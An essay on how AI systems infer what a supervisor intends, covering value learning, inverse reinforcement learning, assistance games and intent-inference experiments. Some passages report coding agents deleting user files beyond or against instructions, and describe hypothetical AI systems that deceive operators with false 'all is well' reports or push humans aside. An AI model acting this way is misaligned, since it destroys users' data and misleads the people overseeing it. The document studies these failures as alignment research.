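# Working out what a human supervisor wants from an AI system when the supervisor can be asked

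## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Goal specification is the part of AI alignment that deals with telling an AI system what to aim at. People specify goals through instructions, examples and answers to questions. Engineers also use reward functions, which give each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers meaning better. All of these specifications nearly always leave out some of what the person wants. The supervisor is the person whose wishes the system should serve, and the supervisor's intent is what they want done, including the conditions they did not state. Working out the intent from the specification is hard in general, but it looks considerably more manageable when the supervisor is available to answer a question.

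### A folder full of old files

A user tells a coding agent, an AI system that reads files and runs commands on a computer, to clear the old files out of a project folder. The folder holds three years of work, including drafts that nobody has opened since the first spring, exported reports, large data sets, and a configuration file that nobody has edited since the project's first week but that the program reads every time it starts. All of these are old, and "clear out" could mean deleting them permanently or moving them into an archive. The user would be content with some of these readings and furious about others. The instruction is therefore underspecified, which means that, given the available context, it fits several courses of action that the supervisor, here the user, would value differently.

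The agent can draw on three sources of evidence. The first is background data about people in general, which shows that they value their work and rarely want to lose it. The second is the set of assumptions behind the request. Someone who asks for a tidier folder expects the project to run afterwards, so the agent should not remove anything still in use. The user left this out because no colleague would have needed telling. Neither source settles whether this user wants the disk space back or just a shorter list of files. The third source is the user, whom the agent can ask whether to delete the files or archive them. The user can answer that in a second, but answering a question about every file would take longer than clearing the folder by hand, so the agent needs the first two sources to narrow its questions to the one worth asking.

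OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that requests that look simple, such as "clean the folder", can involve commands that destroy data. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they ran into edits the user had made while the agent was working. So it trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This training builds in the assumption that the user's changes are there for a reason. OpenAI also added prompting to its command-line tool so that the model would ask the user about such conflicts before going on.

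This did not solve the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that in agentic coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the card describes a model that could treat anything not expressly forbidden as allowed. That is the wrong default for the project folder, since the user never forbade deleting the configuration file and would not have thought to.

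Agents can also lose files without misreading an instruction. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes a developer who asked an agent to organize a desktop and lost 15 years of family photos, which he later restored from a backup. According to the agent's account in a screenshot, its script had removed what it took for a separate, empty folder. Asking first would probably not have helped, because most people would agree to delete an empty folder. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a clearer case, in which the user had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but a cleanup step followed folder links back into the originals and deleted 48,218 live files. Both stories rest on what users posted online, but if they are accurate, the agents knew roughly what the users wanted and failed to do it. Protecting against such failures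 takes backups and tighter permissions, since better guesses about intent mostly don't help.

### Where the question comes from

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives an early statement of the general problem. It was the last of six reports setting out the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of highly capable AI (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Soares imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping test subjects.

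His explanation doesn't require the system to misunderstand anything. He borrows a point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if a goal depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises hard for the goal will often push the other variables to extreme values. Suppose the folder agent's reward went up as the number of old files went down. The reward wouldn't depend on whether the program still runs, so the agent would score highest by deleting every old file, including the configuration file.

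The user's natural response is to patch the goal by adding an exception for configuration files, but the agent then deletes the old test data instead. Soares argues against patching because each patch blocks one route to the bad outcome while the system keeps searching for the nearest route still open. Patching might work for a folder, since it contains only so many kinds of file and a patient user could list them. The argument is convincing when nobody can go through the possible actions in advance, which is the case Soares had in mind.

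Soares proposes indirection instead. No one can write a rule by hand for recognising cats in a video, but engineers can train a system to recognise them. Value learning applies the same idea to goals by having the system infer what people want from data about them. Soares sees two difficulties that also bear on the folder. One is that a system can understand an intention without being motivated to follow it. Humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. So designers have to build the system to pursue the intent as well as work it out.

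The other difficulty is that training data will leave out things that matter. The system then has to notice where its data give no guidance and ask its operators, and it may be bad at telling which gaps are important. Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another about elevation, and asks whether people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. A folder agent like this would ask about file names and sort order before mentioning that it was about to delete something permanently. Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of humans may already have the information needed to tell which questions matter, and that the difficulty is getting it to use that information correctly.

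### Putting numbers on a guess

Most of the technical work treats intent as uncertain and has the system gather evidence about it. The prior is the probability the system gives to each possible intent before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. To get from prior to posterior, the system also needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given intent would act, speak or answer. Without one, the system can't infer what the user wants from what the user does. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and both the user and the agent can have one for, say, handling old drafts.

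The standard human model supposes that people tend to choose what is better for them, with some noise:

P(action | intent) = exp(β × value of the action) / the sum of exp(β × value) over all the actions available

The left side is the probability that a person with this intent takes this action, and exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, they choose at random. If one of two options is better by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. In the limit of infinite β, the person never errs, so every choice shows that the chosen option was at least as good as all the others.

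This is usually called Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason for using the formula besides convenience. It follows from assuming that a person comes, on average, within some margin of the best available result, and assuming as little as possible about them otherwise. A wider margin means a lower β.

Suppose background data give the agent a prior of 60% that the user wants the old files in the folder archived and 40% that the user wants them deleted. The agent then finds that the user moved a batch of old drafts into an archive folder last month. Assume that archiving is better by 1 for a user who wants archiving, and deleting is better by 1 for a user who wants deletion. At β = 1, the first kind of user archives with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. Multiplying each probability by its prior gives 0.44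 and 0.11, so the posterior for archiving is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.11), or 80%. At β = 3, the same observation raises the posterior to 97%.

Suppose the user prefers archives but pressed delete once in a hurry, which the model at β = 1 expects about one time in four. An agent with the right β becomes 64% confident that the user prefers deletion. That favours the wrong option but leaves plenty of reason to ask. An agent that wrongly assumes β = 3 becomes 93% confident, and may well start deleting. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) likewise reports, from experiments and theory, that overestimating β does particular harm to what the system learns, and that estimating β from the person's behaviour helps to avoid this.

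Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust the model. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that the three human models in common use all essentially assume that people are optimal apart from some noise. Real people are more complicated, so the model will be wrong in most situations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports a more encouraging result, that the noisy model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases. This seems right, but one number can't capture every bias. For example, a user who has forgotten that the configuration file exists will make the same mistake every time, which random noise describes poorly.

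The model is popular partly because it covers so many kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, with a mapping from each option to something the machine could do. If the user halts the agent halfway through a deletion, the options were to halt it or let it run, and the user evidently preferred a half-cleared folder to whatever the agent would have done next. An instruction is a choice among the sentences the user could have said. Inverse reward design treats even a reward function this way, as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. However, the system often has to guess the set of options, and this is the model's weak point. If a user deleted a draft without knowing that the archive existed, they didn't choose deletion over archiving, and an agent that assumes they did will learn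 something false.

### Learning the goal from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and the system searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the approach in 2000, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identified the main obstacle as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. For example, a reward function that gives every outcome the same value fits anything a person might do, because it makes no action better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that set the observed behaviour apart from its alternatives as sharply as possible. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement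 Learning* combines prior knowledge with the observed actions to assign a probability to each reward function, rather than picking one.

A user who hasn't deleted a file in three years may value the old files, or may never have found the time to tidy up, which would also explain why they are now asking an agent to do it. Watching the user for longer is a slow way to find out which explanation is right, but a single question can settle it if the user knows the answer and gives it honestly. In an assistance game, the human and the AI share one reward function that only the human knows at the start, and exchanges like this are part of how the AI learns it.

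Soares counts inverse reinforcement learning as one way to build a "do what I mean" system, but he objects that existing versions define preferences over what people observe, while people care about what is actually the case. In his example, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. The second option may rank higher if outcomes are judged by what the operator sees. Similarly, a user who reads "folder cleared, nothing lost" is pleased whether or not it is true.

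### What a solution has to include

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the whole job safe plan identification. He has in mind an advanced AI that pursues limited goals its user gives it one after another. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* defines the problem as how to give such a system examples, answers and instructions so that it can identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task and find an acceptable plan for reaching some of them without bad side effects. The user must also be able to verify, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

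In the folder example, the user wants the stale files out of the way without losing anything they would miss. An acceptable plan might archive every file that the program doesn't read and nobody has opened for a year, then check that the program still starts. The user also needs to be able to verify the plan. If an agent found a perfect plan but presented it as a list of four thousand file names, the user still couldn't tell whether to approve it. A short summary that picked out the doubtful files and gave a reason for each would be better.

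The plan only has to be okay, not the best one. The system still needs some value identification, but only enough to know roughly what sort of world the user would accept once the task is over. Arbital's *Value identification problem* explains value identification as pinpointing valuable outcomes for an advanced agent and telling them apart from other outcomes. Arbital leaves other matters, including corrigibility, outside the definition. A corrigible system doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down.

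### One task or everything a person values

Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a spectrum of how much an agent has to learn about its user. A narrow learner picks up the goals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner works out the person's very long-term preferences, so completely that it could carry on if the person died tomorrow, or rebuild a civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. It is therefore preparing for a world in which it cannot consult anyone.

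*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes the ambitious project as appealing in theory but lists several obstacles to it. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and there may be no single fact about what they want. The system would also have to extend their preferences to situations unlike any they have met, and it is unclear how to do that even with unlimited computing power. The folder agent avoids these problems because it only has to know what the user is keeping the files for, and perhaps who else uses them.

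Definitions of narrow value learning vary a little. *What is narrow value learning?* defines it as any method that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, but not necessarily in unfamiliar circumstances. Plain imitation counts under this definition, even if the system never represents a goal, and so does nearly all work on inverse reinforcement learning. The definition also makes narrowness a matter of degree, from a program that learns which food someone likes to one that learns their life goals and helps achieve them.

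The worry about stopping at the narrow end is that a very capable machine could make far better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want to use them. Fixing small errors in what humans were going to do anyway won't produce such plans. The Arbital essay answers that narrow learning can do more than it seems to, because some of people's everyday goals are very general, such as understanding their own situation better and staying in control of the AI systems they use. A system that learned those two goals well could apply all its ingenuity to them, and could ask when a new situation left it unsure. The essay concedes that nobody yet understands very well how narrow learning relates to the control of superintelligent systems.

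## Learning the goal first or learning it while helping

Engineers can use two different approaches to build a system that is uncertain about what its user wants. In reward learning, one component infers a reward function from data about people, and another then optimises it. In an assistance game, the system learns the goal while it is helping, so asking the user a question is one of the actions it can choose, just like moving a file.

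In the late 2010s, alignment researchers were considering reward learning. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the most ambitious version, in which researchers would apply inverse reinforcement learning to a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function representing human values. They would then train an AI to maximise that function.

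Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in learning goals by watching people. The first is that a robot that adopts a person's reward function as its own will want morning coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if no robot were watching. A person who wants a robot to learn to make coffee will instead explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and let it try even if the first cups are undrinkable. These are good ways to teach, even though they are inefficient ways to get a cup of coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game to allow for this kind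 of teaching.

### The game

An assistance game has two players, a human and an AI, which the literature usually calls the robot. It consists of:

- a set of states s, such as the possible contents of the project folder;
- a set of actions for each player, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
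- a set of reward parameters θ, one for each thing the human might want;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share;
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

At the start, chance picks a state and a θ according to the prior. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't. At each step both players see the state and act, both receive the same reward, and the transition rule produces the next state. The players' two policies together are as good as the total reward they can expect:

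expected value of (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …), where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on

The robot's payoff depends on θ, so it scores well only by doing what the human wants. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, although the rules don't explicitly require either.

If the human's policy is fixed, meaning that for every state and every θ there is a set probability of each human action, the robot can treat the human as part of its environment. For a given θ, it can calculate the probability of each next state by weighting the human's possible actions by their probabilities. The only thing it doesn't know is θ, which stays the same throughout and which the human's actions partly reveal. The robot's side of the game is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one decision-maker with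 part of the state hidden. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this case an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to Rohin Shah and colleagues.

In practice the robot keeps a posterior over θ and updates it after each human action, as the folder agent did when it found the archived drafts. A plan specifies what to do for each posterior the robot might reach. It can include asking whether to archive or delete and then doing what the user says, because the robot can predict how each answer would change its posterior.

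The problem is harder when the human's policy isn't fixed and both players' policies have to be chosen together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this joint problem also reduces to a POMDP, but one in which an imaginary coordinator must specify what the human would do under every possible θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such plans at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human already knows everything to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor. They could then solve somewhat larger games, but planning over every posterior the robot might hold still takes a lot of computation.

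### What learning on the job adds

Shah, the first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, explained the paper's argument on the podcast TalkRL. In reward learning, the control module, which chooses actions, receives a guess about the reward function and can't ask for anything more. The guess may be a set of probabilities over several functions. The paper shows that an assistance game is equivalent to reward learning if it is split into a communication phase followed by an action phase. Anything the assistance game adds must therefore come from mixing communication and action.

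Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A control module that can't ask questions can't plan this way. The folder agent could do much the same while its user is in a meeting. Whether the user wants the unneeded files archived or deleted, the agent has to find out which files the program reads, and it can do that without changing anything.

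Assistance also changes which questions the robot asks. A household robot that only learns the reward function might ask when Alice likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, and eventually where she would hide from Martians, because each answer would tell it something about her preferences. A robot that also plans its own actions can predict that the Martians are unlikely to come up, and can leave that question until they do. It therefore has a reason to skip the kind of pointless question that worried Soares, because the answer wouldn't change what it does.

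The robot can also learn without asking. If it is loading the dishwasher and sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. Shah acknowledges that a reward learner could watch her bake one cake from start to finish and help with the next. Splitting the work into many short rounds of learning and acting would recover more of the advantage of learning while helping, so the gap between the two designs depends partly on how often the system goes back to learning. The gap matters most when the system does something permanent in the first round, such as deleting files.

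Shah was describing how a system behaves, and engineers can use human feedback to train either kind. But the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), seems to encourage the wrong behaviour. In RLHF, people rate a model's responses and the model learns to produce ones they rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that optimising for the ratings of single responses discourages clarifying questions, because a question's benefit comes a turn later. Training can also reward a model for merely looking helpful, because raters can be fooled.

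Shah also said that the paper compares ideal agents and does not address how to build them. His argument therefore supports assistance as a target but does not show that computing it is feasible.

### Teaching and being taught

Alice has been acting as though the robot weren't there, but people who know a robot is learning from them can do better. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies, then a robot makes a much larger batch on its own. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, while the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1.

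Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips. If the human does this, and the robot starts with every θ equally likely and assumes the human is working alone, it concludes only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, and the total of 92 is worth 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. The human gives up 0.04 on their own two items to gain more than 3 overall. Inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if alone, but the human can get a better result from a robot that uses it by acting differently.

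A pedagogic human chooses actions for what they convey. A pragmatic robot assumes the human is choosing actions this way, while a literal robot assumes the human is just doing the task. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show how much can depend on whether the robot is pragmatic or literal.

In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, with the human going first. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one more to place, either at the side or on top. The human wants a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other possible goal is an L, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

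Let b be the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, and suppose that the human never makes a mistake. A human who wants the wide shape and acts as if alone will always place the block at the side. One who wants the L has two equally good moves and picks the side half the time. When the block goes to the side, a literal robot updates by Bayes' rule:

P(wide | side) = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

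From a prior of 0.25, this gives 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4. The robot still assigns the L a higher probability, so it completes the L by putting its block on top. If the human put their block on top instead, the robot would become certain that they wanted the L, because nobody who wanted the wide shape would do that. It would then put its own block at the side, which also completes the L.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call 2b / (1 + b) an inference ceiling. The calculation already assumes a perfectly reliable human, so increasing β, the measure of reliability in the noisy human model, can't raise the posterior further. The ceiling is below one half whenever b is below one third, and then no move by the human produces the wide shape. More generally, if the true goal has k equally good first moves and the rival goal has m, including all of those k, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). The ceiling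 exists because every good first move for the true goal is also good for the rival.

### How a pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling

The pragmatic robot imagines a human who is choosing a move with a literal robot in mind. Suppose this imagined literal robot is a little noisy and usually, but not always, takes the action it thinks best. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrongly placed block loses 1. From the prior of 0.25, with the noise set at β = 1 for the literal robot, the imagined human expects these totals:

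| What the human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

The literal robot is 60% confident of the L when the human puts a block at the side, and it fairly often makes the wrong choice. It is certain of the L when the block goes on top, and it makes fewer mistakes. A human who wants the L had no preference between the two moves when acting alone, but now has a reason to prefer the top, while a human who wants the wide shape still prefers the side. The best move now depends on the goal, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side concludes that the human wants the wide shape, whatever the robot's prior was.

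This depends on the human noticing a fairly small difference and acting on it reliably. Under the same formulas, if the human has β = 3, the pragmatic robot assigns the wide shape a 67% probability and builds it. If β = 1, that probability is only 40%, and the robot builds an L. The difference also shrinks as the imagined literal robot becomes less noisy. If that robot always took its best action, it would build the L after either move, and the pragmatic robot would learn nothing from the human's choice.

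Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in what they call action-separable games. In these games, every goal has at least one best signalling move that no other goal shares. Making that move doesn't lower the players' reward, so the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks whether a game qualifies and, if it does, finds the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. They tested it on the two-shape example. They leave games in which one move is best for several goals to future work.

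A game cannot be action-separable if it has more goals than the human has moves. This is a severe restriction when people can only place blocks, but much less so when they can talk. A user who can type "archive" or "delete" has a separate signal for each intent, and sending it takes almost no effort.

### When people aren't teaching

A pragmatic robot can infer the wrong goal if the human isn't trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, of the two possible mismatches, a pragmatic robot with a human who isn't teaching always does worse than a literal robot with a human who is teaching. A designer who doesn't know which kind of human to expect might therefore prefer the literal robot.

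The block example shows why. Suppose the prior of 0.25 is accurate, so that one human in four wants the wide shape, and nobody makes mistakes. The literal robot always ends up with an L. The pragmatic robot gets everything right if the humans are teaching, but humans who aren't teaching and want an L place their block at the side half the time, and it then builds the wide shape. The share of structures that come out wrong is:

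| | Human acts as if alone | Human is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 25% | 25% |
| Pragmatic robot | 37.5% | 0% |

On these numbers, the pragmatic robot makes fewer mistakes overall when more than a third of people are teaching. A designer can't use the theorem to determine whether more than a third of the robot's actual users will be teaching.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, whether or not the assumption about teaching is accurate, and so give people more control over the outcome. They add that this reduces the overconfidence of literal robots. Their reply does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares average performance and the reply is about what outcomes a person can bring about. Someone who gets the wide shape from the pragmatic robot by accident can put the block on top next time, but no move will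 get the wide shape from the literal robot.

This seems a good reason to prefer the pragmatic robot when the same person will work with it many times and can undo its mistakes. It is a much weaker reason for a folder, where the user may give only one instruction and the first misreading may permanently delete something. Neither robot in the example can ask "wide or L?", though the answer would tell it what the human wants, whether the human is literal or pedagogic.

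### How large a game anyone can solve

Two recent lines of work address the amount of computation needed to find good policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same short game repeatedly. In each round, the human sees a θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees only the human's action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

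The number of possible policy pairs grows very fast. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure how well a pair of players learns by its assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned)

Their algorithms are efficient and work for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as the square root of T if the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. In the long run, the players therefore earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm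 can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

The guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm, which works out a good joint plan and sticks with it long enough for the assistant to catch up. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, as if the folder's owner scored each clean-up. The result shows that learning to assist isn't hopeless in principle, but it assumes a human who behaves much more systematically than most users.

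Laidlaw and colleagues took a more practical approach with an assistant for Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten types of block, counting air. A correct change to a block earns 1 point and an incorrect change loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The assistant can do some of the work, such as digging a foundation, with very little knowledge of the goal, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

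A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this task. Early in training, almost any block the assistant placed was wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. This helped a little, but they warn that it no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant trained this way may get more reward by stopping the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. Even with a further fix, the best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

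Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search relies on known rules and a known score, but an assistant isn't given the human's next action or the reward. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from what has happened so far, and searches using the predictions. With a simulated human, it built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well with the search switched off after training, so its lead doesn't come from extra computation during use.

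The simulated human had to resemble a real one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) had already found that help that ignores a person's ongoing learning can be worse than no help. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight human models with the recordings. A model close to the standard noisy one predicted people's individual actions badly and finished 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42%. Pure imitation predicted actions well but built too slowly. The most useful models combined imitation with planning, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose one that finished 44% in five minutes.

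They then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others itself.

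The AssistanceZero result is good evidence that a system can learn a complicated goal from a person's ordinary behaviour while helping. It is weaker evidence about the usual way of training chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with imitation and not with full RLHF, which they found hard to apply to the game. It also provides no evidence about asking questions, since the assistant could only move, place blocks, break them or wait.

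Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to apply the approach to language models. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a human who knows the description, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would benefit from asking about whatever the first message left out. It would benefit less from deception, because the judge would have the description and wouldn't rely on the simulated user's impression. The judge could still make mistakes, and the simulated user might answer questions more patiently than a real one.

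One proposal for a coding assistant is to use a set of tests as the goal and hide some of them from the user, so that the assistant gains by fixing bugs the user would never notice. A hidden test could check that the program still starts after the folder has been cleared. A test for whether this user will miss a particular draft would be much harder to write, so the assistant would still have to ask.

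## Using background data about people to form a first guess

A good prior reduces the number of questions an agent has to ask. Suppose the folder agent can think of 16 things its user might mean, all equally likely. If each yes-or-no question rules out half of them, the agent needs four questions. If background data instead show that one of the 16 has an 80% probability and the rest are equally likely, the agent can ask about the likely one first, and it needs about 1.8 questions on average. A user who wants one of the other 15 has to answer about five, one more than if the agent had no prior. A prior that is right about most people therefore adds little work for everyone else, as long as the agent asks. If it acts on its guess without asking, those users get the wrong result.

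### Six levels of knowing what someone means

Yudkowsky's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, on Arbital, ranks AI systems on six levels by how much they know about the people they work for. Its example is an AI told to cure a patient's cancer.

At the lowest level, the AI understands nothing about human intentions. It doesn't know that people would prefer the patient to live, so the user might have to veto a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, and has to check every other side effect separately. At the next level, Do What You Don't Know I Dislike, the AI has a general notion of human health and knows that people care about it. It plans to seal any blood vessels it cuts, and it needs fewer rounds of questions to reach a plan the user will accept.

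At Do What You Know I Understood, the AI also models what people believe and reports where its own expectations differ from theirs. For example, it might warn the doctors that the treatment will leave the patient infertile if they seem not to have realised this. Do What I Know I Mean requires a psychological model that predicts how users behave, beyond a list of things they care about. An AI at this level could read a large amount of online writing and guess that the user wants the patient cured because they care about the patient's health. Language models learn from this kind of writing, so this is the level that current systems come closest to by design.

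The last two levels go beyond what the user currently thinks. At Do What I Don't Know I Mean, the AI notices that some further fact might change the user's mind. It should warn the user about that fact rather than act on what it thinks the user would have said, unless people trust its model of them a great deal. At the top level, extrapolated volition, the AI does what it thinks the user, or everyone, would ask for if they were as smart as the AI.

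Yudkowsky sees several risks in moving up. An AI that makes its own plans from a rich model of its user has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. This may matter less if the model only flags problems in plans that come from elsewhere. Accurate models of people might make it easier for the AI to deceive its programmers if something else went wrong. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be someone who can suffer, a possibility known as mindcrime. An AI that asks users what a wiser version of them would want might expose them to harmful ideas. Programmers who see their wishes come true at once and without effort also face a moral hazard.

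The risk closest to everyday use is the one Arbital calls the Valley of Dangerous Complacency, where the AI is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and the user has stopped looking for mistakes. People may be tempted to skip checking when the AI works only 99% of the time, rather than 99.999999%. Suppose a user gives an agent ten tasks a day. At 99%, the agent makes a mistake every ten days on average, but about half of all users would see none in the first week and might reasonably stop checking. At 99.999999%, the average wait for a mistake is about 27,000 years. Improving the agent's priors makes this problem worse at first and better later, because users stay alert when the agent often guesses wrong.

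### What an unbroken vase implies

Agents can get background data from the place they work in. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In its example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is fragile and Alice has been walking around the room, so it would probably be broken if she didn't care about it.

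Inverse reinforcement learning needs to see what a person did over time. Here, as Shah explained on TalkRL, the robot sees only the final state and has to work out what might have led to it, which requires knowing how the world works. The calculation adds up every possible past:

P(state now | θ) = the sum of P(past | θ) over all the pasts that end in this state

As in the assistance game, θ stands for what the human wants, and the noisy human model gives the probability of each possible past. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the θ that makes the present state most probable.

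A simplified case shows how strong the evidence can be. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which knocks the vase over. If she doesn't care about the vase, the chance that it is still standing is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If breaking it lowers her reward by 3, then at β = 1 she takes the safe route 95% of the time, and the vase survives all ten crossings with probability 0.62. Starting from even odds, a robot that finds the vase intact becomes 99.8% confident that she cares about it, compared with 66% after only one crossing. The robot learns almost nothing about whether she likes carpets, because the room looks the same either way.

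Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the stated reward left something out. They added the inferred reward to the stated one, because a robot that follows the inferred reward alone infers that Alice likes things as they are and usually does nothing. They compared the RLSP robot with three others. One followed only the stated reward. Another was also penalised for changing anything it could measure. The third used relative reachability, which penalises a robot for making situations unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing.

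| | Vase in the way | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Vase far from Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty for any change | Works | Fails | Fails | Works if the penalty is small | Fails | Works |
| Relative reachability | Works | Works | Fails | Works if the penalty is small | Fails | Works |
| RLSP | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Fails |

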